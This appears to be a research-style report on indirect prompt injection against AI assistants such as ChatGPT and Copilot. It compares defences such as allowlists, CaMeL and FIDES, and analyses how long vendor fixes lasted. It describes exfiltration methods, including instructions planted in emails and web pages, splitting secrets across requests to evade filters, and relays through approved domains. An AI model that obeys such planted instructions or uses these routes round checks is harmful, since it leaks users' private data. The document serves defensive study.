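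For these tests, Google had switched off the defences that run outside the model. The requested actions were also harmless, so a model might resist an obvious theft more often. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with the outside defences on, the agents still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with about 25 attempts in each.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks and found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Stronger instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, but their effect on ordinary tasks varied between models.

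Training and classifiers are already widely used because they leave the assistant's features intact. OpenAI has also developed GPT-Red, which, according to Kurakin and colleagues, uses an attacking model to make the defending model more robust. None of these methods guarantees that the model will ignore a planted instruction.

### Microsoft's layers

Under its stated strategy, Microsoft accepts that some planted instructions will succeed. It wrote in July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, that it designs its systems so that a successful injection does not harm customers. It compared this to software protections that stop an attacker from exploiting a memory error without removing the error.

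The strategy has three layers. The first uses system prompts and Spotlighting to make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text. The second uses Prompt Shields to scan for attacks that remain. The third limits the damage through access controls, blocked exfiltration channels and requests for the user's approval.

The access controls limit what data the assistant can gather. A company can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them, which protects those files even if the model obeys an attacker. This doesn't protect a login code in an ordinary, unlabelled email, and it also stops employees from using Copilot to summarise the protected files.

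Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls this kind of approval potentially very effective but acknowledges that it makes the product less convenient. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that frequent approvals scale poorly, make people less vigilant and take away the autonomy that makes agents useful.

Microsoft has also invited outsiders to attack its defences, in a challenge called LLMail-Inject. More than 800 people took part, and Microsoft published over 370,000 of their prompts. It has developed an experimental detector, TaskTracker, which looks for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity instead of in the text.

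ReLeak later got through all three layers of Copilot's defences. Layers make an attack harder, but the strategy depends on the last one to prevent harm after an injection succeeds. That layer had the same weakness as a series of point fixes, because Microsoft had to find every channel.

### Restricting every outgoing request

A network control checks requests after the model has decided to make them, so an attacker can't defeat it just by persuading the model. In *Silent Egress*, researchers at eBay compared such controls with defences in the prompt.

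Their test assistant used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and had a secret key in its input. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the software automatically added the page's text and description to the model's input. The researchers hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, telling the model to send the key whole or in four pieces. They delivered the page either directly or through a redirect. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the attacker's server.

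To compare the defences, the researchers ran the simplest attack 30 times against each one. In this attack, the instructions were in the body of the page and the key was sent whole.

| Defence | Model tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around outside text | 100% | 100% |
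| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

When the software allowed only approved domains, the model tried to contact the attacker in every test, but the software blocked each attempt. The tags, which resemble one version of Spotlighting, made no difference, although they might work better with a larger model.

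The results for the filters are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks certain words, and *Silent Egress* uses one of them, "collect", in its sample attack address, but an attacker could choose another word. With the filter for random-looking text, the model didn't attempt any requests, but a filter that only checks requests can't by itself explain why the model stopped making them.

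Splitting the key across requests helped the attacker avoid filters that examine one request at a time. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell by 73%, from 96.7% to 26.3%. Averaged across the test conditions, the assistant still contacted the attacker's server in about 77% of runs with a split key, compared with 99% when it sent the key whole. Some of the split keys may have arrived incomplete.

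A list of approved domains guarantees only that the assistant won't contact other domains directly. The researchers used an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so they did not test redirects, relays or storage with readable logs, which had defeated such lists in ChatGPT and Copilot. They acknowledge that attackers could use redirects or compromised sites on approved domains.

The list also has to cover every part of the product that can make a request, including the kind of background file processing ReLeak used.

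Strict lists work better for a company agent that needs only a few internal services than for an assistant that has to browse the web. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT instead permits individual addresses that are already public, and its optional Lockdown Mode switches off live web access. OpenAI describes the address rule as one layer alongside training, monitoring and other controls.

### Withholding one of three abilities

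Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outside communication) into a design rule. Its example of an agent with all three is an email agent that reads the existing inbox, summarises messages from anyone and sends replies.

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, says Meta's rule generalises Willison's idea. Under the rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things outside itself. The third includes sending messages, but also actions such as deleting a file.

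Opening Ana's mailbox gives the assistant two of the abilities that Meta's rule limits, because the mailbox holds both private messages and text from strangers. The assistant could still write a summary, but it couldn't send an email, open a web address or display an outside image. To send replies, it would have to read only messages from trusted senders or have Ana approve each reply.

The rule prevents data theft even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, but someone has to correctly identify every way the agent can communicate with the outside. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes many of these channels, though its HTML preview could still open a window and leak data. An agent without access to private data could still follow an attacker's instructions to post spam.

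An attacker could also use memory to get around Meta's limit, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives as two abilities "within a session". Instructions planted in memory, as in SpAIware, could take effect in a later session in which the agent can access private data and send messages. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat the stored memory as untrusted input.

### Tracking untrusted data

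Some newer designs let an agent have all three abilities but restrict how it combines them. They build on an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send her login code to an attacker as well.

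With CaMeL, the planning model receives only Ana's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, gives them to the reading model to summarize, and sends the summary to her manager. The reading model receives the planted instruction and may follow it, but it can only change the summary. It can't search the mailbox, change the recipient or make the program send a second email.

The reading model could still put the login code in the summary if the code was in one of the morning's emails. In CaMeL, the software that runs the program therefore also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy whenever the program uses a tool, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A policy could stop the email if Ana's manager isn't allowed to read everything that went into the summary.

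Microsoft's FIDES differs in letting its planning model choose each step as it goes. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. FIDES normally replaces Ana's emails with variable names, so the planning model can pass them to a separate reading model without seeing their contents. If the planning model opens an email itself, FIDES marks the model's whole context as untrusted and can then refuse any action that would have serious consequences.

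Combining data also combines its labels, so only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If one message is restricted to Ana and her bank, and another to Ana and a colleague, only Ana may read a summary of both. Sending it to her manager would then require her approval, even though nobody had attacked her. A less strict policy could skip this approval because the decision to send the summary came from Ana's own request.

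FIDES can also pass the planning model a limited answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence and, unlike free text, cannot contain new instructions.

### What the guarantees leave out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, but a planted instruction could still make the result wrong, for example by making the summary misleading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to tasks that don't fit the design because the untrusted data itself specifies the necessary actions. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

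Information can also leak through the agent's choice of action. FIDES guarantees that the agent won't copy private data into a forbidden request, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn a limited amount about that data. ZombieAgent sent data through such choices. FIDES makes them harder for an attacker to control because a policy can stop the attacker's text from directing the agent's actions.

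CaMeL's stricter mode addresses the same problem by also tagging results that depend on a choice the program made using untrusted or private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow only the data are not enough for some plans.

Assistants like Copilot also need a check on the answers they show users. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested checks actions but treats answers as harmless. It would not have checked EchoLeak's image, which was part of an answer, but developers can extend the checks. Microsoft later suggested treating displayed links as public unless they lead to an approved host. That still wouldn't stop data leaking through a relay such as Bing if Microsoft had approved it.

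CaMeL's protection can also fail in a system of several agents, even when each agent uses CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider.

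The proposed solution sends instructions and data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate data channel. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were fairly weak by current standards.

Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested designs of this kind on fixed attacks, as they had earlier tested classifiers. The team also tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack, so it is only limited evidence that checks outside the model are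 harder to defeat.

### The cost in completed tasks

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The table gives Costa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o without attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
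| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some failures were by design, such as when FIDES refused to make a payment based on an untrusted file. In others, the model confused variable names or opened data it did not need. A better model can avoid these mistakes, and with OpenAI's o1 the travel result rose to 68%.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies between tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite completion rates on AgentDojo of 77% with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes the model more expensive to run. On a set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

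### From research to products

Microsoft released FIDES to developers in May 2026 as an experimental, optional part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It also worked with GitHub to add experimental support for FIDES to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant for programmers. Neither announcement says that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses FIDES. The papers on CaMeL discussed here don't name any major product that uses it.

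Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and can take sensitive actions. It says ordinary tools are enough if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer. The checks add some work to every action, and hiding untrusted text requires a second model.

Microsoft's example is an agent that handles public bug reports on GitHub. A planted instruction tells it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private, so it blocks the public comment or asks the user to approve it. This works even if the model follows the planted instruction.

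But the developer has to label the tool that reads the file. By default, FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if the developer forgets the label, the agent could post the secrets. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

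## Whether the fixes lowered exposure or moved it

FIDES and CaMeL have barely reached products, so people who use ChatGPT and Copilot still depend mostly on fixes to individual flaws. Such a fix can work as intended yet leave users no safer if attackers switch to another route. A fix that eventually fails may also have prevented a lot of harm before then.

Exposure is the chance that an attack on a user succeeds, multiplied by the value of what it can take, and added up across all users. For one year, if pᵢ is the chance for user i and vᵢ is the value of that user's data:

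exposure = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ

Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing data worth $500 to them. Their total exposure is $50,000 a year. The vendor releases a fix that halves each person's chance, but the number of users triples. Exposure rises to $75,000, although it would have been $150,000 without the fix. The fix should be judged against what exposure would have been for the same product in the same year without it, which nobody can observe.

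Total exposure could easily have risen while OpenAI was closing attack routes, because the products kept growing. When Radware published ZombieAgent, it put ChatGPT at more than 800 million weekly users. It also noted that any service a user connects to ChatGPT can both hold data worth stealing and deliver the planted instructions. Each new connection therefore raises both the chance of an attack and the value of the data it can take.

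### How long the fixes lasted

The table shows how long after each fix someone reported another successful attack on the same product or a closely related one. It gives a range or a limit where the exact dates are unknown.

| Fix | Fix date | Next successful report | Days between | Kind of re-exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, limits on images | May 2023 | 10 February 2024, hidden data in Microsoft 365 Copilot links | 255 to 285 | New channel |
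| Bard, images | By 19 October 2023 | 4 April 2025, Gemini links | At least 533 | New channel |
| ChatGPT website, url_safe | About 20 December 2023 | Same day, single letters | 0 | Bypass |
| GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code, images | June 2024 | About June 2025, CamoLeak on the website | About 365 | New channel |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, links | By 2 July 2024 | January 2025, EchoLeak | At least 183 | Probably a bypass |
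| ChatGPT apps, url_safe | September 2024 | Early October 2024, Azure storage | Under 40 | Bypass |
| Gemini, delayed tool invocation | Between February and August 2025 | 17 August 2025, misleading "yes" | Under 200 | Bypass |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | May 2025 | 15 August 2025, links in diagrams | 76 to 106 | Probably a new channel |
| Comet, first fix | 27 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 1 | Unclear |
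| ChatGPT Deep Research, ban on changing URLs | Early August 2025 | 26 September 2025, ZombieAgent | About 50 | Bypass |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, links in diagrams | By September 2025 | 16 October 2025, fonts | 16 to 62 | New channel |
| Copilot Personal, Reprompt | 13 January 2026, according to one weak source | December 2025, CoSnitch | Reported before the fix | Possibly a bypass |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | By 4 June 2026 | 29 July to 20 August 2026, ReLeak through Bing | At least 55 | Reused relay |

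Five of these fixes lasted from less than a day to about nine weeks: both url_safe releases, Comet's first fix, the Deep Research ban and the fix for diagrams. The Bing relay came back after at least eight weeks, and the attack using links in diagrams came about three months after the EchoLeak fix. For the Bing Chat, Bard, GitHub and 2024 link fixes, the next report came at least six months later. The interval for Gemini's delayed tool invocation is uncertain, but it was at most six and a half months.

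The ShadowLeak fix had lasted about seven weeks when ZombieAgent came. Radware dates the fix to early August, though OpenAI did not confirm it until 23 days before ZombieAgent.

Bypasses generally appeared sooner than new channels, and the three longest intervals all ended with a new channel. One likely reason is that a researcher who has just reported a flaw already has a working attack to adapt, while a new channel may not exist until the vendor adds another feature.

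The time between a fix and its bypass also depends on how much data an attack must take to count as a success. Rehberger got single letters past url_safe on the day he noticed it, but he reported the Azure route, which could carry whole passwords, more than nine months later. The diagram attack that followed the EchoLeak fix required a click. The next zero-click theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through fonts, came about five months after that fix.

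The table includes only fixes that were followed by a later attack, so it cannot show how long a typical fix lasts. It leaves out NotebookLM, for example, where nobody is known to have reopened the image leak. Recent fixes have also had little time to fail. By 5 December 2026, Microsoft's three ReLeak fixes had been in place for between 20 and 79 days.

Users were not necessarily safe during these intervals either, because the next route may have been open the whole time, even if no one had looked for it yet.

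### The case that exposure moved

As an invented example, suppose a product has ten possible routes for sending data out, and each is open with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%. If the vendor permanently closes one route, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96.0%.

Closing five of the ten routes still leaves an 83.2% chance that at least one of the other five is open. The vendor has to close nine to bring that chance below half. On these assumptions, a vendor could fix every reported flaw for years without making much difference to an attacker who is willing to search.

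Some cases fit the view that the fixes moved exposure rather than lowering it. Microsoft stopped attackers from taking data out of Copilot through links, then through the Teams route EchoLeak used, then through diagrams, fonts and Bing's image search, but researchers could still steal confidential data from Copilot in August 2026.

Attackers can also move between products. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, June 2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A fix to one assistant doesn't protect users of another, and an attacker who doesn't care whose data they steal can choose the least protected assistant. Ian Beer of Google's Project Zero expects this of attackers in general, writing that they "take the path of least resistance" (Beer, 2022).

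### What the ten-route picture gets wrong

Real routes are not independent. Suppose all ten depend on one shared check that has a 30% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one route is open is then only 30%, and repairing the check closes them all. OpenAI's public-URL rule is a partial example. Where it applies, it stops ChatGPT from adding data to any address, whether on Azure, Bing or the attacker's own server. Shared parts can also increase exposure. Copilot's list of approved domains included Bing, which helped both an attack that arrived by link and one that arrived by email.

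The calculation also treats all open routes as equally useful. In practice an attacker will use the best one, so closing it can reduce the expected loss a lot even if several poor ones remain.

A fix that limits an attacker to one character per request can protect long secrets more than short ones. Suppose ChatGPT sends each request to the correct address 95% of the time. An attacker who can put a whole 40-character key into one address gets the key 95% of the time. With one request per character, all 40 requests succeed only 12.9% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A six-digit login code needs only six requests, which all succeed 73.5% of the time. The fix would cut the risk to the key by more than four-fifths but the risk to the code by less than a quarter.

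A real attacker might do better by repeating the theft and comparing the results, and the model may make fewer mistakes than this. Three days after first reporting ZombieAgent, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version and confirmed a success rate of 100%.

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, by Check Point Research, argues that every new tool gives attackers more to work with. If a vendor closes one attack route each quarter while its new features open another, the number of open routes stays the same. The fixes would still be useful, because without them the number would grow.

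### The case that exposure fell

In April 2023, an attacker who could get ChatGPT to obey a planted instruction could steal a summary of the whole conversation using only an ordinary image. EchoLeak had to overcome four obstacles, and SearchLeak needed three weaknesses to work together. Attacks with more steps take more skill to develop, and the vendor can stop them by blocking any one step.

The extra difficulty mainly affects whoever finds the attack first, because others can copy a working method with little effort once it is public. A long chain therefore protects users best if the vendor breaks it before publication, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. OpenAI did not do this with the Azure route, which still worked months after Rehberger presented it.

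Some routes also carried less data than before. ZombieAgent sent one character at a time, whereas ShadowLeak had sent a name and address together. Radware tried a version of ZombieAgent that used images in the victim's browser, and described it as less reliable and easier to block than sending the data from OpenAI's servers. Images had been the easiest way to steal data from ChatGPT in 2023, so this is good evidence that OpenAI had made them less useful to attackers.

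Attackers could take less data through images and web addresses than before, but newer tools such as code environments gave them other ways to take a lot. In early 2026, they could use domain-name lookups to send summaries of a conversation out of ChatGPT's code environment. That summer, Copilot's code environment could send data directly to an outside server.

Rehberger, who had been bypassing url_safe since OpenAI introduced it in December 2023, considered the company's public-URL rule a significant improvement. He wrote on Embrace The Red that attacks had become more complex but that leaking small amounts of information still seemed straightforward, which fits the calculation for the key and the login code.

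Vendors also closed many flaws before anyone is known to have abused them. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen attackers use ShadowLeak, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the domain-name flaw. How much this helped depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found those flaws or copied the published versions.

### Why the number of bypasses is a poor measure

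Researchers reported far more attacks in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, but part of the increase came from more people looking for them. If ten teams each have a 10% chance per year of finding a way around a fix, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 65%. With thirty such teams, it is 96%, even though the fix is no weaker.

Interest in the subject has grown. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included agents' memories and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Cato used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws, which suggests that each team can now also test more ideas. Attackers can use the same tools, so a flaw that becomes easier for researchers to find may also become more dangerous.

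New features also add to the number of reports. The reports on Copilot's diagrams, page previews and file creation concern features the 2023 chatbot lacked. They show that the later product had flaws, but they provide little evidence about whether Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat's images worked.

Security companies also benefit from publicity, so they have a reason to look for dramatic results and give them memorable names. Radware ended its ZombieAgent report by inviting readers to test its product for protecting AI agents, and advertised a webinar about the attack. The flaws were real, since OpenAI and Microsoft fixed them, but the desire for publicity makes companies much more likely to publish a successful bypass than a failed one.

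Unpublished failed retests are probably the largest gap in the public record. If five teams had tried and failed to reopen NotebookLM's image leak, the fix would deserve much more confidence than it does now, but the record would look the same. Conversely, some fixes may look sound only because nobody has examined them. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) observes that researchers often report a flaw without checking how the patch works.

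The report warns that the number of zero-days found each year, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, can't show whether security is improving. The number may rise because flaws are easier to exploit, but also because defenders detect more of them or because better defences force attackers to use several flaws where one used to be enough. In a simple count, SearchLeak's three weaknesses would look worse than one, although needing all three made the attack harder.

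Duplicate reports might be more informative. Google considers it a good sign when different people find the same flaw, because this suggests that attackers have fewer flaws to choose from and that each fix is more likely to disrupt someone's attack. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate animal populations. If two teams independently find ten flaws each and five are on both lists, the product probably has about 20 flaws of that kind (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If only one is on both lists, the estimate is 100.

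Several such overlaps have occurred. Tenable acknowledged that Rehberger had published similar research on url_safe while Tenable was waiting for OpenAI to fix the Bing route. OpenAI had already found the domain-name problem when Check Point reported it. But people who read each other's work tend to search in the same places, which makes the estimate too low. Only the vendors know how many reports they reject as duplicates, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

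### What attackers have actually done

Real attackers did plant instructions for AI systems in 2026, but most of the attempts that researchers found on public websites were crude.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They then checked the matches and removed articles and tutorials about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

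Many of the injections came from website owners who wanted to annoy, identify or keep out automated visitors. Others tried to improve a company's reputation or make an AI system recommend a particular website. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the cases, and the most common one told the model to return random numbers.

The researchers also tested the instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a page. The highest success rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When models received more of the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%. These low rates apply to the crude instructions already on the web. They do not show how the same models would respond to an email that someone had refined by testing it on them.

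Google did a similar search of an archive containing two to three billion pages per month. It looked for typical injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found only a few attempts to steal data, all less sophisticated than the attacks in security research. Attackers did not seem to be making large-scale use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

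Both searches would have missed some of the most dangerous attacks. EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI and read like an ordinary message to a colleague, so a search for suspicious phrases would probably have missed it. An archive of public web pages also contains no private emails, shared documents or calendar invitations, and Google's search left out most social media.

Other companies found signs of criminal intent:

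- Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases on live websites, with aims that included financial fraud, deleting data and stealing API keys.
- Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw a website try to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.
- The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July.
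- In August Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

The most relevant case for assistants that read email came in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. Criminals were now using the same entry point as EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak, which had all begun with an email.

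Nobody has publicly confirmed, though, that criminals stole data through any of the ChatGPT or Copilot flaws in the table. If few criminals tried to exploit these flaws, the fixes have prevented little harm so far, and their main value is that they closed the flaws before criminals became more capable.

As with ReLeak, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. Phone spyware shows that attacks can go unreported. In 2022, nobody publicly reported a zero-click attack using a previously unknown flaw, but Google stated that several attackers had and were using such attacks.

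### The comparison with other software

Fixes have also failed to last in ordinary software. In June 2022 Stone found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected so far that year were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. The common claim that half of 2022's zero-days were variants comes from this count. By the end of the year the figure was 17 of 41, or about 41%, still well above the quarter that Project Zero had found for 2020.

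Google calls a patch correct if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw, and comprehensive if the vendor applies it everywhere the flaw exists. The first version of url_safe was neither, because it let single letters through and was missing from the iPhone app. Vendors make the same two mistakes when they patch ordinary software.

The percentages can't be compared directly, because Google counted flaws that attackers had used against real people, whereas nearly every ChatGPT and Copilot case is a researcher's demonstration. What counts as a variant is also unclear. If the shared cause is the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, almost every later attack is a variant of the first. The table has four clear cases out of 13, and perhaps six, if only attacks that defeat the same check count. Even that share would be misleading, because the table includes only fixes that were followed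 by another attack.

Vendors can often fix an online assistant for every customer without anyone installing anything, as Microsoft did when it repaired EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers. Fixes for phone software can take months to reach users. In July 2022 a researcher reported a flaw in ARM's Mali graphics software, which many Android phones use. ARM released a fix in October, but Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, and Android did not include the fix until April 2023. ChatGPT's apps were also slower to fix in 2023, because OpenAI had to add url_safe to each one separately.

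Web browsers offer a closer parallel for whether attackers simply move elsewhere. The number of zero-days found in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Google attributed this partly to stronger browser defences and partly to attackers moving to zero-click attacks on other parts of a device. The number found outside browsers also fell, from 43 to 26, when it should have risen if attackers had only moved. Some of those attacks may have been missed, because zero-click attacks are harder to detect.

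Unlike most fixes to ChatGPT and Copilot, the protections that Chrome, Safari and Firefox had added made whole groups of flaws harder to exploit, including flaws that nobody had found yet. OpenAI's public-URL rule and Lockdown Mode are closer to these protections than to the repair of a single link or image, so the browser figures are better evidence for broad restrictions than for narrow fixes.
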